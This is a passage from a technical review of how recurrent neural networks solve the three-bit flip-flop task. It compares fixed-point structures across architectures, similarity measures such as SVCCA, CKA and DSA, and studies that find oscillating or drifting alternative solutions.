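where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match.

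A two-bit example shows what they respond to. Suppose one network holds its memories at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and another holds them in an altered version of that square. For the four resting states alone, the measures are:

| Alteration | SVCCA (average correlation) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the square | 1 | 1 |
| Stretch it threefold along one axis | 1 | 0.78 |
| Move the corner (1, 1) to (3, 3) | 0.97 | 0.77 |

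These alterations need not change the number of memories or the saddles between them, so two networks can differ in geometry and still store and switch bits in the same way.

The activity of the trained flip-flop networks always traced out roughly the corners of a cube, but comparing the networks with SVCCA revealed systematic differences. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted these differences using multidimensional scaling, which places each network on a plane so that the distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible. Networks with tanh units grouped by architecture, and vanilla networks grouped by activation function. CKA gave similar groupings.

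These groupings are poor evidence that the networks work differently. On the integration task, untrained networks could have a higher SVCCA correlation with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did. SVCCA evidently picks up features of the activation function that have little to do with solving the task.

### Comparing the fixed points

The other comparison ignored geometry. For each network, Maheswaranathan and colleagues built the directed graph of fixed points described earlier, running the network 100 times from near each point. The graph is in effect a table of probabilities, and the distance between two networks is the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries in their tables.

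The hand-built three-unit network shows how sensitive this distance is. Runs from a saddle at the midpoint of an edge split evenly between two memories, those from a face centre among four, and those from the centre of the cube among all eight. With only 100 runs per point, the distance between two identical copies of this network would be about 0.5 by chance alone. If one edge saddle in the second copy led to two entirely different memories, the distance would rise to about 1.1. The measure can therefore detect a change in where a single saddle leads, at least in a network this regular.

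When Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the trained networks by this distance, the groupings by architecture and activation function largely disappeared. They concluded that all the architectures reach very similar solutions, with eight stable fixed points for the memories and saddle points that direct the state between them.

### Why the architectures can agree

The update rules explain part of this agreement. At a fixed point of a UGRNN, the old and new states are equal, so h = g h + (1 − g) c, which rearranges to

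(1 − g)(c − h) = 0

The gate is always below 1, so h must equal c at a fixed point. The same condition defines the fixed points of a vanilla network with the same weights W and offsets b, so the two networks have the same fixed points.

The gate does change how quickly the state settles. If a small displacement in a vanilla unit shrinks to a fraction μ of its size per step, a gate with value g changes that fraction to g + (1 − g)μ. Near a memory of the single unit with w = 2, μ is about 0.17. A gate value of 0.9 raises the fraction to about 0.92, so the state returns to the same memory much more slowly.

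This argument applies fully to the UGRNN but only partly to the GRU, because the GRU's second gate changes c and so can move the fixed points. It does not apply to the LSTM, so the LSTM's agreement with the vanilla network is more informative. The 16-unit LSTM in Golub and Sussillo's demonstration also had eight stable points with saddles between them.

Activation functions make a larger difference to how a network can store a bit. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, point out that a single ReLU unit, unlike a tanh unit, cannot hold two stable states. If the unit's current value is h, its next value is max(0, wh + b). The graph of this function bends only upwards, so it can cross the line where the new value equals the old at most twice, and only the first crossing can be stable.

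Two ReLU units that inhibit each other are enough:

dx/dt = −x + max(0, 1 − 2y)

dy/dt = −y + max(0, 1 − 2x)

This pair of ReLU units has stable fixed points at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a saddle at (1/3, 1/3). The readout x − y is +1 at the first stable point and −1 at the second, so the pair stores one bit. Three such pairs have 27 fixed points, with the same types and connections as those of the three tanh units. A ReLU network can therefore have the same fixed-point graph as a tanh network even though its units interact differently.

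### How strong the evidence for universality is

The comparison required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. They call this requirement the method's one major limitation. They discarded less than 10% of the networks, and this level of agreement is strong evidence for a shared solution. If the searches had missed points at random, the counts would have varied much more.

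But the discarded networks were the ones certain to differ, so the remaining graphs were bound to look more alike than those of the whole population. The discarded networks may also have been unevenly spread across architectures. Each combination of architecture and activation function accounts for 360 of the 2,880 networks, so a loss of just under 288 could have removed almost 80% of one combination. The paper does not break down the losses by architecture.

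Comparing two graphs requires matching the fixed points of one network to those of the other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided a difficult search for the best match by sorting the points by their readout, first by output 1, then by output 2, then by output 3. This is reasonable for the flip-flop, where each memory has its own triple of outputs. But four memories have a first output close to −1, and in a strict sort, tiny differences such as −0.99 against −1.01 would determine their order before output 2 was considered. Rounding the outputs first would prevent this, but the paper does not mention it. Sorting errors would make identical networks look different, so they could not produce a false match, but they could obscure a real difference between architectures.

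The plots support a narrower claim than universality. If networks do not group by architecture, architecture does not explain the differences between them, but networks with the same architecture could still differ between seeds.

The evidence is weakest for the saddles. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot the fixed points of only the representative flip-flop network mentioned earlier, and do not report how many saddles of each type the others had.

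The saddles varied much more in *From Redundancy to Minimality*. Three-bit networks trained directly with six ReLU units had only about 24% of the expected saddles, even fewer than the reduced networks described earlier. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the 2019 graph uses a saddle's position only for sorting. The regular grid of saddles seems unnecessary for good performance, since the larger parent networks had fewer of the expected saddles than the reduced networks but generally made fewer errors.

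Maheswaranathan and colleagues also counted slow points as fixed points, so some of the eight "stable fixed points" may hold a bit for not much longer than a 100-step training trial.

Within the 2019 study, the result did not fully extend to the integration task, where an ideal network has a continuous line of fixed points. On that task, the fixed-point graphs grouped by activation function. Tolmachev and Engel found that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks also arranged their fixed points differently on three other tasks, one of which required a choice between two kinds of evidence. On that task, irrelevant inputs stronger than those in training affected the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks. They therefore argue that two networks can share a fixed-point graph without being equivalent.

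Later summaries sometimes drop these limits. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of neural computation, cites the 2019 study as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to "dynamically equivalent solutions". Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote only that the structure "often appears universal". In mathematics, two systems are equivalent in this sense only if their paths correspond throughout the state space. The 2019 graphs show only where a network goes when it starts close to a fixed point.

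### Later replications

Jarne repeated the task with 400 tanh units, using backpropagation through time instead of the FORCE method used in 2013. The training set had more than 15,000 series of 350 time points, with 10% noise on the inputs, and the target outputs changed 20 milliseconds after each pulse. Jarne plotted the activity of four trained networks along its three directions of greatest variance. The eight memories formed a cube-like shape in every plot, oriented differently in each network. *What you need to know to train recurrent neural networks* (Jarne, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes this as a reproduction of the 2013 result and adds that the cube's characteristics depend on the individual network.

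The different orientations are not evidence of different solutions. A perfect cube has the same variance in every direction, so slight irregularities determine the axes the method finds and how the cube appears in the plot. The cube itself is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any network that performs the task must produce eight output triples that form a cube, and the outputs are weighted sums of the activity. The plots also show that these eight groups account for much of the variation in activity. Jarne did not report a search for fixed points, so the plots do not establish that the network is at rest in each group.

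Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, did search for fixed points, and in a wider range of networks. Besides a vanilla RNN, a GRU and a minimal gated unit equivalent to the UGRNN, they trained two kinds of neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). In these models, a feedforward network with several layers computes the velocity of the state. Their gated version follows

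τ dh/dt = G(h, u) ⊙ (−h + F(h, u))

where F is the feedforward network, G is a gate between 0 and 1 for each unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. As in the UGRNN, the gate changes the speed but not the location of the fixed points.

In the flip-flop networks, F had three hidden layers of 100 units, while the state had 6, 12 or 18 dimensions. Each trial lasted one second, divided into 100 steps, with an average of 12 pulses across the three channels. With 12 or 18 dimensions, all five network types reached a mean squared error below 0.01. With 6, the three gated types still did, but the error was 0.033 for the vanilla RNN and 0.016 for the ungated neural ODE. Three tanh units are enough in principle, so the vanilla RNN probably did worse because of training rather than because it had too few units.

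Every network with an error below 0.01 had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of outputs. This extends the 2019 result to models that use a deep network to compute their velocity, and to state spaces far smaller than 64 dimensions. Kim and colleagues show the fixed points of only one of these networks, an 18-unit vanilla RNN, and do not compare the saddles across architectures.

### When the pulses vary in size

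Kim and colleagues then changed the task so that each pulse took a random value between −1 and 1, which the matching output had to hold until the next pulse. Eight memories are no longer enough, because the network has to store three continuous values. An ideal solution is a solid cube in which every point is a fixed point. These points are marginally stable, because the state must neither return to its old value after a pulse nor drift away from its new one.

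This version was harder to learn. Kim and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings for each type of network. With 6 dimensions, the gated neural ODE reached an error below 0.01, and no other type got below 0.025. With 100 dimensions, the GRU and the gated neural ODE reached 0.01, while the vanilla RNN and the minimal gated unit reached 0.016.

To see how the networks stored the values, Kim and colleagues searched from 10,000 visited states and computed the largest real part among the eigenvalues at each fixed point they found. A value close to zero indicates marginal stability. The 100-dimensional networks gave these results:

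| Network | Median | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 2.59 | −1.97 to 6.36 |
| Minimal gated unit | −0.47 | −0.47 to −0.47 |
| GRU | −0.03 | −0.47 to 0.07 |
| Neural ODE | 4.99 | −1.63 to 9.45 |
| Gated neural ODE | 0.84 | −0.46 to 1.70 |

If these rates are per second, as the time constant in the equation implies, a displacement with a rate of −0.47 shrinks to about 62% of its size over a one-second trial, and one with a rate of 2.59 grows about 13-fold. Kim and colleagues conclude that gated networks rely mostly on marginally stable points, while the vanilla RNN may combine stable and marginally stable ones. Judging by their medians, however, more than half of the points they found in the vanilla RNN were unstable. These unstable points were scattered around the stable ones, and Kim and colleagues suggest that they may help direct the state, much as saddles do in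 the original task.

Architecture matters more when the network must hold a continuous value than when pulses are always +1 or −1. A gate makes it easy to slow changes in the state, which helps the network hold a continuous value. To hold one of two values, a network needs only an attractor, which it can form without a gate.

A two-dimensional gated neural ODE makes the effect of the task easy to see, because one can draw all its arrows on a plane. Kim and colleagues trained it on four versions of the two-bit task:

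| Pulses | Structure after training |
|---|---|
| −1 or +1 on each channel | four stable fixed points |
| any value from −1 to 1 on each channel | a square of nearly fixed points |
| −2 to 2 on channel 1, −1 to 1 on channel 2 | a rectangle |
| both channels at once, at a distance of 1 to 2 from zero | a disk with a radius of about 2 |

In the last case, the pulses never required the network to hold values near zero. A ring of fixed points would have been enough, but the trained network also had fixed points inside the ring. Kim and colleagues suggest that crossing the middle may be the fastest way from one value to another, and training did not penalise it. The extra fixed points were partly useful, because the network held values at distances of 0.5 to 1 from zero with an error of only 0.005, although it had never seen such pulses. For pulses at distances of 2 to 4, outside the disk, the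 error was 0.49.

### What makes trained networks more alike

The 2019 study varied the network design and kept the task fixed at three bits. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead trained 3,400 vanilla tanh networks on four tasks, including flip-flops with different numbers of channels, and measured how much independently trained networks differed. Their standard setting was 50 networks of 128 units for each task.

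They measured variation at three levels. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which fits a linear rule to each network's activity and compares the rules. For weights, they took the difference between two recurrent matrices after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. For behaviour, they used the spread in errors in conditions not covered in training, which for the flip-flop were trials twice as long.

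| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | falls | rises | falls |
| Stronger feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty that favours low-rank or sparse weights | falls | falls | falls |

Adding channels was the main way of making a task more complex. Networks that had to store more bits developed more similar dynamics, even though their weights differed more. This is consistent with Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. On this view, the agreement between three-bit networks is partly due to the number of bits, and networks trained on a one-bit task should agree less.

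A plausible cause of the opposite trend in the weights is feature learning, the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal responses rather than reusing the random ones it started with. More complex tasks produced more feature learning, so the weights moved further from their different starting points. When Huang and colleagues increased feature learning directly, by changing how the output and the learning rate scale, the dynamics again became more similar and the weights less similar.

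Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar but their errors on unfamiliar trials more variable, and Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Similar dynamics on the training task therefore do not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. If pulses keep arriving at the same rate, lengthening the flip-flop trials does not change the typical gap between pulses, so it hardly tests whether a network could hold a bit for much longer than it did in training.

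Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant as they increased network width, because wider networks in standard training tend to rely more on their random initial responses, which by itself makes networks differ. With this control, variation fell at all three levels as width increased. The researchers tested the weight penalties mainly on a task in which the network compares two pulses, and found similar effects on the other tasks.

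This study cannot show whether different architectures reach the same fixed points, because it used only one architecture. It also measured how similar the networks were without counting their fixed points, so a fall in variation could come from more regular memories, more regular saddles or more similar paths between them. Huang and colleagues note that future work could examine which factors favour each solution in tasks that have several qualitatively different ones.

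Trained networks can also be similar even when many other solutions exist. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* found that wider image classifiers have a larger share of directions in which a small weight change leaves the outputs almost the same. The paper suggests that larger networks have more alternative solutions nearby, even though training reaches a narrower set of them. In the paper's 64-unit flip-flop networks, gradual weight changes along such directions could remove the eight stable fixed points while the networks continued to perform the task.

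## Networks that solve the task in other ways

The three-bit task specifies only the three outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of unit activities, so a network with 64 units has at least 61 independent directions in which its activity can change without affecting any output. These directions span the readout null space. The activity could keep changing within this space between pulses while the outputs stay correct, so the task does not require the network to settle at a fixed point.

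Four studies describe networks that perform a flip-flop task without the usual stable fixed points and saddles. In one, ordinary training produced such networks. In the others, researchers added terms to the training loss or changed the weights of a trained network.

### A bit stored as an oscillation

In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained networks of 50 tanh units on a set-reset flip-flop and three other small logic tasks. This one-bit flip-flop has separate channels for set and reset, both carrying only positive pulses, whereas each channel in the three-bit task carries both commands. A set pulse switches the output to a high level, and a reset pulse switches it to zero instead of −1.

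Jarne used ordinary backpropagation through time on 15,000 examples with 10% input noise. The initial recurrent weights were either independent random numbers or a random orthogonal matrix. Jarne trained more than 20 networks per task with each type of initialization and classified them one by one from plots of their activity. In most flip-flop networks, the high state was a fixed point. The low state was a fixed point in some networks, but in others the units kept oscillating, each with its own amplitude and phase, and the readout combined these oscillations into an output of zero.

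For example, the oscillations of three units cancel if their activities are 0.5 cos φ, 0.5 cos(φ + 120°) and 0.5 cos(φ + 240°), where the angle φ grows at every step. These activities sum to zero for every φ, so with equal readout weights the output stays at zero while the units keep oscillating.

An oscillating network would also need a constant component to produce a high output, because oscillations around zero average to zero. This may be why Jarne found sustained oscillations more often in the low state than in the high one. In the three-bit task, both stored values require a nonzero output, so an oscillating memory may be harder to learn.

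The eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix help explain which kind of state a network forms. When the activity is small, tanh is almost linear, and each step multiplies the activity by this matrix. Training moved a few eigenvalues outside the unit circle and left the rest close to where they started. A real eigenvalue above 1 makes the activity grow until tanh holds it at a constant level, as in the single unit with w = 2. A complex pair outside the circle makes the activity rotate as it grows, and tanh then limits it to a steady oscillation. Most of the flip-flop networks had both kinds of eigenvalue. The angle of the complex pair roughly determines the frequency of the oscillation. For example, eigenvalues of 1.1 ± 0.3i turn the state by about 15° per step, so a cycle takes about 24 steps.

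Jarne found no difference in accuracy between the fixed-point and the oscillating solutions. A stable oscillation is also an attractor, since nearby states return to the same cycle. In principle, it can hold a bit as long as a stable fixed point can.

Jarne sees the result as extending the 2019 study of universality, not contradicting it, because that study never stated that each task allows only one structure. She argues that simple binary tasks leave a network more freedom. Her later three-bit networks fit this view, since all four that she plotted had their memories at the corners of a cube. But the two tasks differ in output levels as well as number of bits, so the comparison does not establish which difference matters.

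### Training a network together with its linear approximation

The usual analysis finds a network's fixed points after training and linearises the network around them. It doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a given state, and errors build up when the linear systems run for many steps. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained the network and its linear approximation at the same time to avoid both problems (*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*).

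The approximation, called JSLDS after the paper's title, has its own state a. At each step, a small additional network E uses the previous state to choose an expansion point e, and a linear rule then gives the next state:

aₜ = e + J(e)(aₜ₋₁ − e) + B(e)uₜ, with e = E(aₜ₋₁)

J(e) is the Jacobian of the RNN at e with zero input, and B(e) contains the derivatives with respect to the inputs. Both are computed from the RNN's weights, so only E adds new weights. If e is a fixed point of the RNN, the rule is the ordinary linearisation around e.

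For the three-bit task, Smith and colleagues minimised

L = 3 L_RNN + L_JSLDS + 100 Rₑ + 10 Rₐ

The four terms are:

- L_RNN is the output error of the RNN.
- L_JSLDS is the output error of the linear approximation.
- Rₑ is the sum over time of |e − F(e, 0)|², where F is the RNN's update rule. It is zero only if every expansion point is a fixed point.
- Rₐ is the sum over time of |a − h|², the squared distance between the two systems' states.

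Each part of Rₑ is the quantity q from the usual search for fixed points, apart from a factor of ½. The search therefore takes place during training and can change the network as well as the candidate points.

The RNN was a GRU with 100 units. Smith and colleagues gave each channel two input lines, one for +1 and one for −1, so that the network did not have to respond nonlinearly to the sign of an input. Each trial lasted 25 steps, and at every step each channel was equally likely to carry −1, 0 or +1.

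A standard GRU trained on this task had stable fixed points at the corners of the cube and saddles between them. A GRU co-trained with the JSLDS instead had eight marginally stable fixed points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The linear approximation used only these eight. When Smith and colleagues searched the co-trained GRU with a looser threshold, they also found slow points between the corners, but these were marginally stable, not saddles.

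Co-training gave the same result when it started from different random weights and when it started from the weights of a trained standard GRU, so the added terms could convert one solution into the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that co-training makes the corners less stable and the saddles less unstable, until both are marginal.

Without saddles, the network needs another way to respond to some pulses and ignore others. Left eigenvectors of the Jacobian describe how it does so. A left eigenvector ℓ with eigenvalue λ satisfies ℓJ = λℓ. If δ is the displacement of a from the expansion point, multiplying the linear rule by ℓ gives

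ℓδₜ = λ ℓδₜ₋₁ + ℓB(e)uₜ

The number ℓB(e)uₜ measures how much of the input enters the mode with eigenvalue λ. This contribution persists if λ is close to 1 and disappears after a step if λ is close to 0. A pulse therefore has a lasting effect only if ℓB(e)uₜ is nonzero for a mode whose eigenvalue is near 1.

Smith and colleagues calculated this number at each of the eight points for the nine leading left eigenvectors and all six possible pulses. It was essentially zero except for pulses that would flip a bit. At (−1, +1, −1), these were +1 on channel 1, −1 on channel 2 and +1 on channel 3. The other three pulses repeat a stored value and had almost no effect. The readout showed the same pattern, which allowed an output to change on the same step as its pulse.

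Because J(e) and B(e) differ between memories, the same pulse can flip a bit at one point and do nothing at another, which a single linear system could not do. After a flip, E selects the expansion point of the new memory.

Smith and colleagues measured the linearisation error as |h − h_lin| / |h|, where h is the RNN's state and h_lin is the linear prediction. They averaged it over held-out trials and repeated the experiment with ten networks for each method. The JSLDS had much smaller errors than the standard method, even though its test was harder, because it ran through whole trials on its own predictions. The standard method's predictions diverged when run this way, so they restarted it from the true state at every step.

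The JSLDS describes the co-trained GRU well, but co-training changes the GRU so that it no longer works like a standard one. This does not always happen. Co-training hardly affected the solution when Smith and colleagues applied it to a task that requires integrating one of two noisy signals.

### Penalising resemblance to an earlier network

Qian and Pehlevan wanted several different solutions to the same task, so that neuroscientists could compare more than one hypothesis with recordings from the brain. Random initial weights did not provide them, since their 40 ordinarily trained networks were too alike. They therefore trained a reference network, and then a second network with an added penalty:

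L′ = L + 0.05 r²

r² = 1 − min |XM − Y|² / |Y|²

Here L is the usual output error, X is the new network's activity, Y is the reference network's activity, and the minimum is over all matrices M. If a linear formula predicts Y perfectly from X, r² is 1. In practice, they added a small term to keep the calculation stable. They call the method Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation because one can repeat it, penalising a third network for resembling either of the first two.

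The penalty applies only to activity in the readout null space, which does not affect the output. Any two networks that solve the task produce nearly the same outputs, so the rest of their activity has to match, and penalising that match would interfere with solving the task.

The penalty measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference's, because predicting in the opposite direction can miss a copy. Suppose a new network copied the reference's activity into three of its dimensions and filled the others with strong, irrelevant noise. In a batch of 32 trials of 100 steps, the reference's three signals would predict only about 3/3,200, or 0.1%, of the new network's activity, so the two networks would look unrelated even though they solved the task in the same way. CKA has the same weakness. The new network's activity would still predict the reference's perfectly, so the penalty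 would detect the copy.

Qian and Pehlevan used continuous-time networks with 128 tanh units and trained each for at least a million iterations. Each channel received a pulse with probability 0.1 at each step. They then searched for fixed points in the reference network and in two successive alternatives.

| Network | At the eight output states | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | stable fixed points | saddles along the edges of the cube |
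| First alternative | no fixed point that stabilises any output state | two groups of unstable points, with saddles that appear to connect them |
| Second alternative | unstable fixed points | saddles often out of line with the edges |

In both alternatives, the activity oscillated around unstable fixed points. The search accepted slow points with q as high as 5 × 10⁻⁴, where the state still moves by about 0.03 per step. This loose threshold makes the absence of stable points in the first alternative more convincing, but it also means that some of the unstable "fixed points" in the second may be slow points rather than true fixed points.

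The fixed points lose stability as a side effect of the penalty, which does not refer to them. This is probably because a memory held at a fixed point leaves a constant pattern in the null space, from which a linear formula can often recover the bits and predict the reference. If the activity rotates, the same bit corresponds to different patterns at different times, and no single formula works. Qian and Pehlevan observed such a rotating code in another task, in which the network had to remember an angle.

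The alternatives made "slight but noticeable" output errors, according to Qian and Pehlevan. Across the study's three tasks, ordinary networks typically did better under the conditions used in training. When Qian and Pehlevan varied the noise and trial length on the flip-flop, most of the networks performed almost identically, but the second alternative had a moderate, significant advantage at high noise.

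They relate this advantage to a theoretical argument by Laura Ritter and Angus Chadwick that the most efficient and noise-resistant memories use rotating activity in many dimensions. The evidence from the flip-flop is limited because it comes from one network of each kind. The first alternative, which also oscillated, did not show the same advantage.

### Changing the weights while preserving the outputs

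A penalty during training can lead to a network far from the reference, with no indication of how the two are connected. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, a team led by Ann Huang, who also led the 2025 study of 3,400 networks, started from a trained network and changed its weights gradually while keeping its outputs almost the same. The starting network is called the anchor. For a set of test inputs, the function-matching loss measures how far the outputs have moved from the anchor's:

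L(θ) = ½ · average of |f_θ(input) − f_θ₀(input)|²

Here θ stands for all the weights and offsets, θ₀ for their values in the anchor, and f for the outputs. At the anchor, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Directions with large eigenvalues of H affect the outputs strongly, and directions with eigenvalues near zero hardly affect them.

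The anchors were 64-unit tanh networks with 4,611 weights and offsets. The largest eigenvalue was about 10.8, so by this formula a step of length 1 in its direction would raise the loss by 5.4. About 96% of the directions had eigenvalues less than a thousandth as large. The same step in any of them would raise the loss by less than 0.0054, so training barely constrains most combinations of weights.

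The flat directions change as the weights move, so Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC) proceeds in small steps:

1. Find the directions in which the loss is nearly flat at the current weights.
2. Take a step along a randomly chosen heading within them.
3. Take 12 gradient steps on the function-matching loss to restore the outputs.
4. Keep the new weights if the task error is below 0.01. Otherwise, undo the step and halve the step size.

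The undirected walks ran for 600 steps, and the team recalculated the flat directions after every 20 accepted steps and after every rejection. In other walks, the team steered the network away from the anchor by following the gradient of a distance measure, either 1 − CKA or dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), the measure of dynamics from the 2025 study. To preserve the network's outputs, the team multiplied each component of the gradient by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the eigenvalue of H in that direction and μ is a small constant. This nearly removes the components in sharp directions and leaves those in flat directions almost unchanged.

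HNC preserves the anchor's outputs, not just the task error, because training stops before the error reaches an exact minimum and the effect of the small remaining slope adds up over many steps. In a deliberately unfavourable 300-step test, walks based on the task error increased that error roughly tenfold, while walks based on the anchor's outputs kept it within 10% of its starting value.

These walks started from five anchors, each with the usual eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Undirected walks replaced these points with a continuous region of activity that had eight distinct parts, one for each memory. Between pulses, the activity that affects the outputs stayed at eight compact points, while the activity in the readout null space kept drifting within the part for the current memory. The steered walks changed the number of fixed points and produced other shapes.

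The team compared 131 networks: one anchor, ten independently trained networks, and all the saved stages of three undirected, three CKA-steered and three DSA-steered walks. All had an accuracy above 0.999, but accuracy does not reflect small errors in the size of the outputs. Training had continued until the error fell below 0.00005, whereas it could reach 0.01 during the walks, which corresponds to a typical output error of about 0.1.

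The undirected walks ended no further from their anchors, as measured by CKA and DSA, than independently trained networks are from one another. A network can therefore lose all eight fixed points without being unusual on either measure. The steered walks moved much further on both measures, even though their weights changed less.

In a comparison over 600 steps, HNC also produced less similar networks than training with a simple penalty on similarity, at every level of task error. Penalised training exceeded the error limit within its first 20 steps and gained nearly all its difference from the anchor while the error was high. It then returned to good performance. HNC stayed below the limit throughout, so its networks belong to one connected region of weights that perform the task.

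To search beyond that region, the team alternated HNC walks with new training runs that penalised similarity to all earlier networks. All eight networks in the resulting chain had accuracy above 0.999. Two of the newly trained networks had no stable fixed points, and the last round produced solutions whose stable fixed points outnumbered the memories.

In the networks without stable fixed points, the linear rules that DSA fits to the activity had eigenvalues concentrated near +1 and −1. An eigenvalue near −1 means that part of the activity changes sign at every step. For example, a single unit that follows the rule hₜ = tanh(−2hₜ₋₁) settles into alternating between about +0.96 and −0.96. A search for fixed points finds only the unstable point at zero and misses this stable alternation.

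The team also used steering to favour small outgoing weights, which let it delete 53 of an anchor's 64 units and keep 100% accuracy. That left 11 units, while a hand-built network needs only three.

### Whether longer delays require stable points

Networks can also perform the task with oscillating, marginally stable or drifting memories, but ordinary training favours the fixed-point solution on the three-bit version. Qian and Pehlevan's 40 networks were similar, and the 50 ordinarily trained networks that Ann Huang's team compared by CKA formed almost a single point on the map. The three-bit networks without the usual stable points were all produced with an added penalty, co-training or HNC.

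The bias arises mainly from where training starts. When the team resumed ordinary gradient descent for 8,000 steps from each steered endpoint, the task error fell, but the weights moved only a short distance and came no closer to the anchor. Gradient descent can therefore stay near an unusual solution that it would rarely reach from random weights. In their work on the simplicity bias, Turner and Barak similarly found that networks that began with separate attractors kept them.

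These experiments may have made remembering too easy. A channel received a pulse on average every 1.5 steps in the JSLDS study, every 3.3 in the HNC study and every 10 in Qian and Pehlevan's. In the JSLDS study, only about one gap in 59,000 would last more than ten steps if trials never ended. A network whose memory faded over 100 steps would make few errors in these conditions. With longer gaps or stronger disturbances, stable fixed points should have an advantage, because they correct small errors continuously.

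A simple calculation supports this for marginally stable points. Suppose independent noise of the same typical size displaces the state at every step, and the eigenvalue is λ. In the linear approximation, the accumulated displacement levels off at about 1/√(1 − λ²) times the noise in one step. This factor is 1.01 for the stable point of the single unit with w = 2, where λ is about 0.17, and 4.5 for λ = 0.975. For λ = 1, the displacement grows without limit. Smith and colleagues left the effect of co-training on robustness to larger studies.

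The HNC networks provide more direct evidence. The CKA-steered and DSA-steered endpoints matched the anchor on ordinary trials, but each did worse on some harder ones. After a disturbance to the hidden state, the CKA-steered endpoint recovered its outputs less well than the anchor. The DSA-steered endpoint gradually lost its memory during long periods without input, and it was the first to lose accuracy when pulses became rare.

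But the loss of fixed points does not by itself explain these failures. The undirected endpoint had lost all eight, yet the team did not single it out for poor recovery or forgetting. Its reported weakness was with pulses of unusual size. Weak pulses reduced its accuracy before they reduced the anchor's, and strong pulses reduced only its accuracy. Qian and Pehlevan's second alternative, whose corner points were unstable, did better than ordinary networks at high noise.

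A need for long memory also cannot explain why ordinary training produces stable points. The HNC anchors formed stable points with a pulse every 3.3 steps on average, and the drifting networks could handle the same conditions.

The reply is more convincing as an argument for attractors in general than for fixed points in particular. To hold a bit indefinitely despite small disturbances, a network needs a region that attracts nearby states, holds them until a pulse arrives, and always produces the correct output. A stable fixed point is the smallest such region, but a stable oscillation also qualifies, and so could a larger region within which the activity drifts. Simulations cover only a limited time and a limited set of disturbances, so they cannot settle whether the eight drifting regions meet these conditions. A direct test, which none of the four studies ran, would be to continue training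 the drifting networks with much longer gaps and see whether their activity contracts to fixed points.

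## The flip-flop network as a test for methods of analysis

Ordinary training on the three-bit task nearly always produces eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. Researchers can therefore test a new method by checking whether it finds what they expect in a flip-flop network. They have tested Golub and Sussillo's FixedPointFinder, the JSLDS of Smith and colleagues, and Dabholkar and Barak's search for basin boundaries this way.

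The expected answer is a small set of separate points, so mistakes are easy to spot, and a three-dimensional drawing can show the whole set. The inputs are zero between pulses and do not depend on the network's outputs, so a search for fixed points applies directly. For similar reasons, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, made the task the "entry-level" test in a collection of simulated datasets for neuroscience, expecting it to give developers "clear and unambiguous feedback". The published version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), changed this to "relatively unambiguous".

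A method's result can be checked against either the fixed points of the particular trained network, which a search can find from its weights, or the ideal 27-point grid of the hand-built three-unit network. Trained networks usually match the grid at the eight memories but often differ from it at the saddles, so a correct description of a trained network can disagree with the grid.

### Comparing networks

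SVCCA and CKA compare the shapes of two networks' activity, and they can separate networks whose fixed-point graphs agree. Building those graphs requires access to each network's update rule. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ann Huang's team used in both of the studies described earlier, needs only recorded activity. Ostrow and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Geometry* (2023). It has three steps:

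1. Extend each recorded state with the states from the preceding moments. This is called a delay embedding.
2. Fit a linear rule to the extended states, so that a matrix A multiplied by the present extended state predicts the next one.
3. Measure how much the two networks' matrices differ after the best possible rotation or reflection.

An oscillation shows why the past states help. Suppose a signal follows cos(15°·t). Its present value does not determine the next one, because the signal may be rising or falling. With one earlier value, a linear rule is exact:

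xₜ₊₁ = 1.932 xₜ − xₜ₋₁

A linear rule for the original state of a flip-flop network cannot have eight separate fixed points. A linear rule can approximate more complicated dynamics if it uses more past values or a nonlinear transformation of the state.

The distance in the third step is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. If A₁ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and A₂ has the same entries in the opposite order, the distance is zero. If both entries of A₂ are 0.9, it is 0.4. Rotations cannot undo a stretch, but rescaling can. If the analyst first rescales the extended states so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, any invertible linear change to a network's activity leaves only a rotation or reflection for C to remove.

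Versteeg and colleagues use an angular version of the distance, which ranges from 0 to π/2. The values often cover only part of this range, so the ranking of distances is more informative than their size.

Ostrow and colleagues used flip-flop networks to show that DSA gives small distances between networks with the same dynamics, even when geometric measures separate them. The test depends on the 2019 finding that these networks share a fixed-point structure. The evidence for that finding is weakest at the saddles, so a small distance could also mean that DSA fails to detect real differences there.

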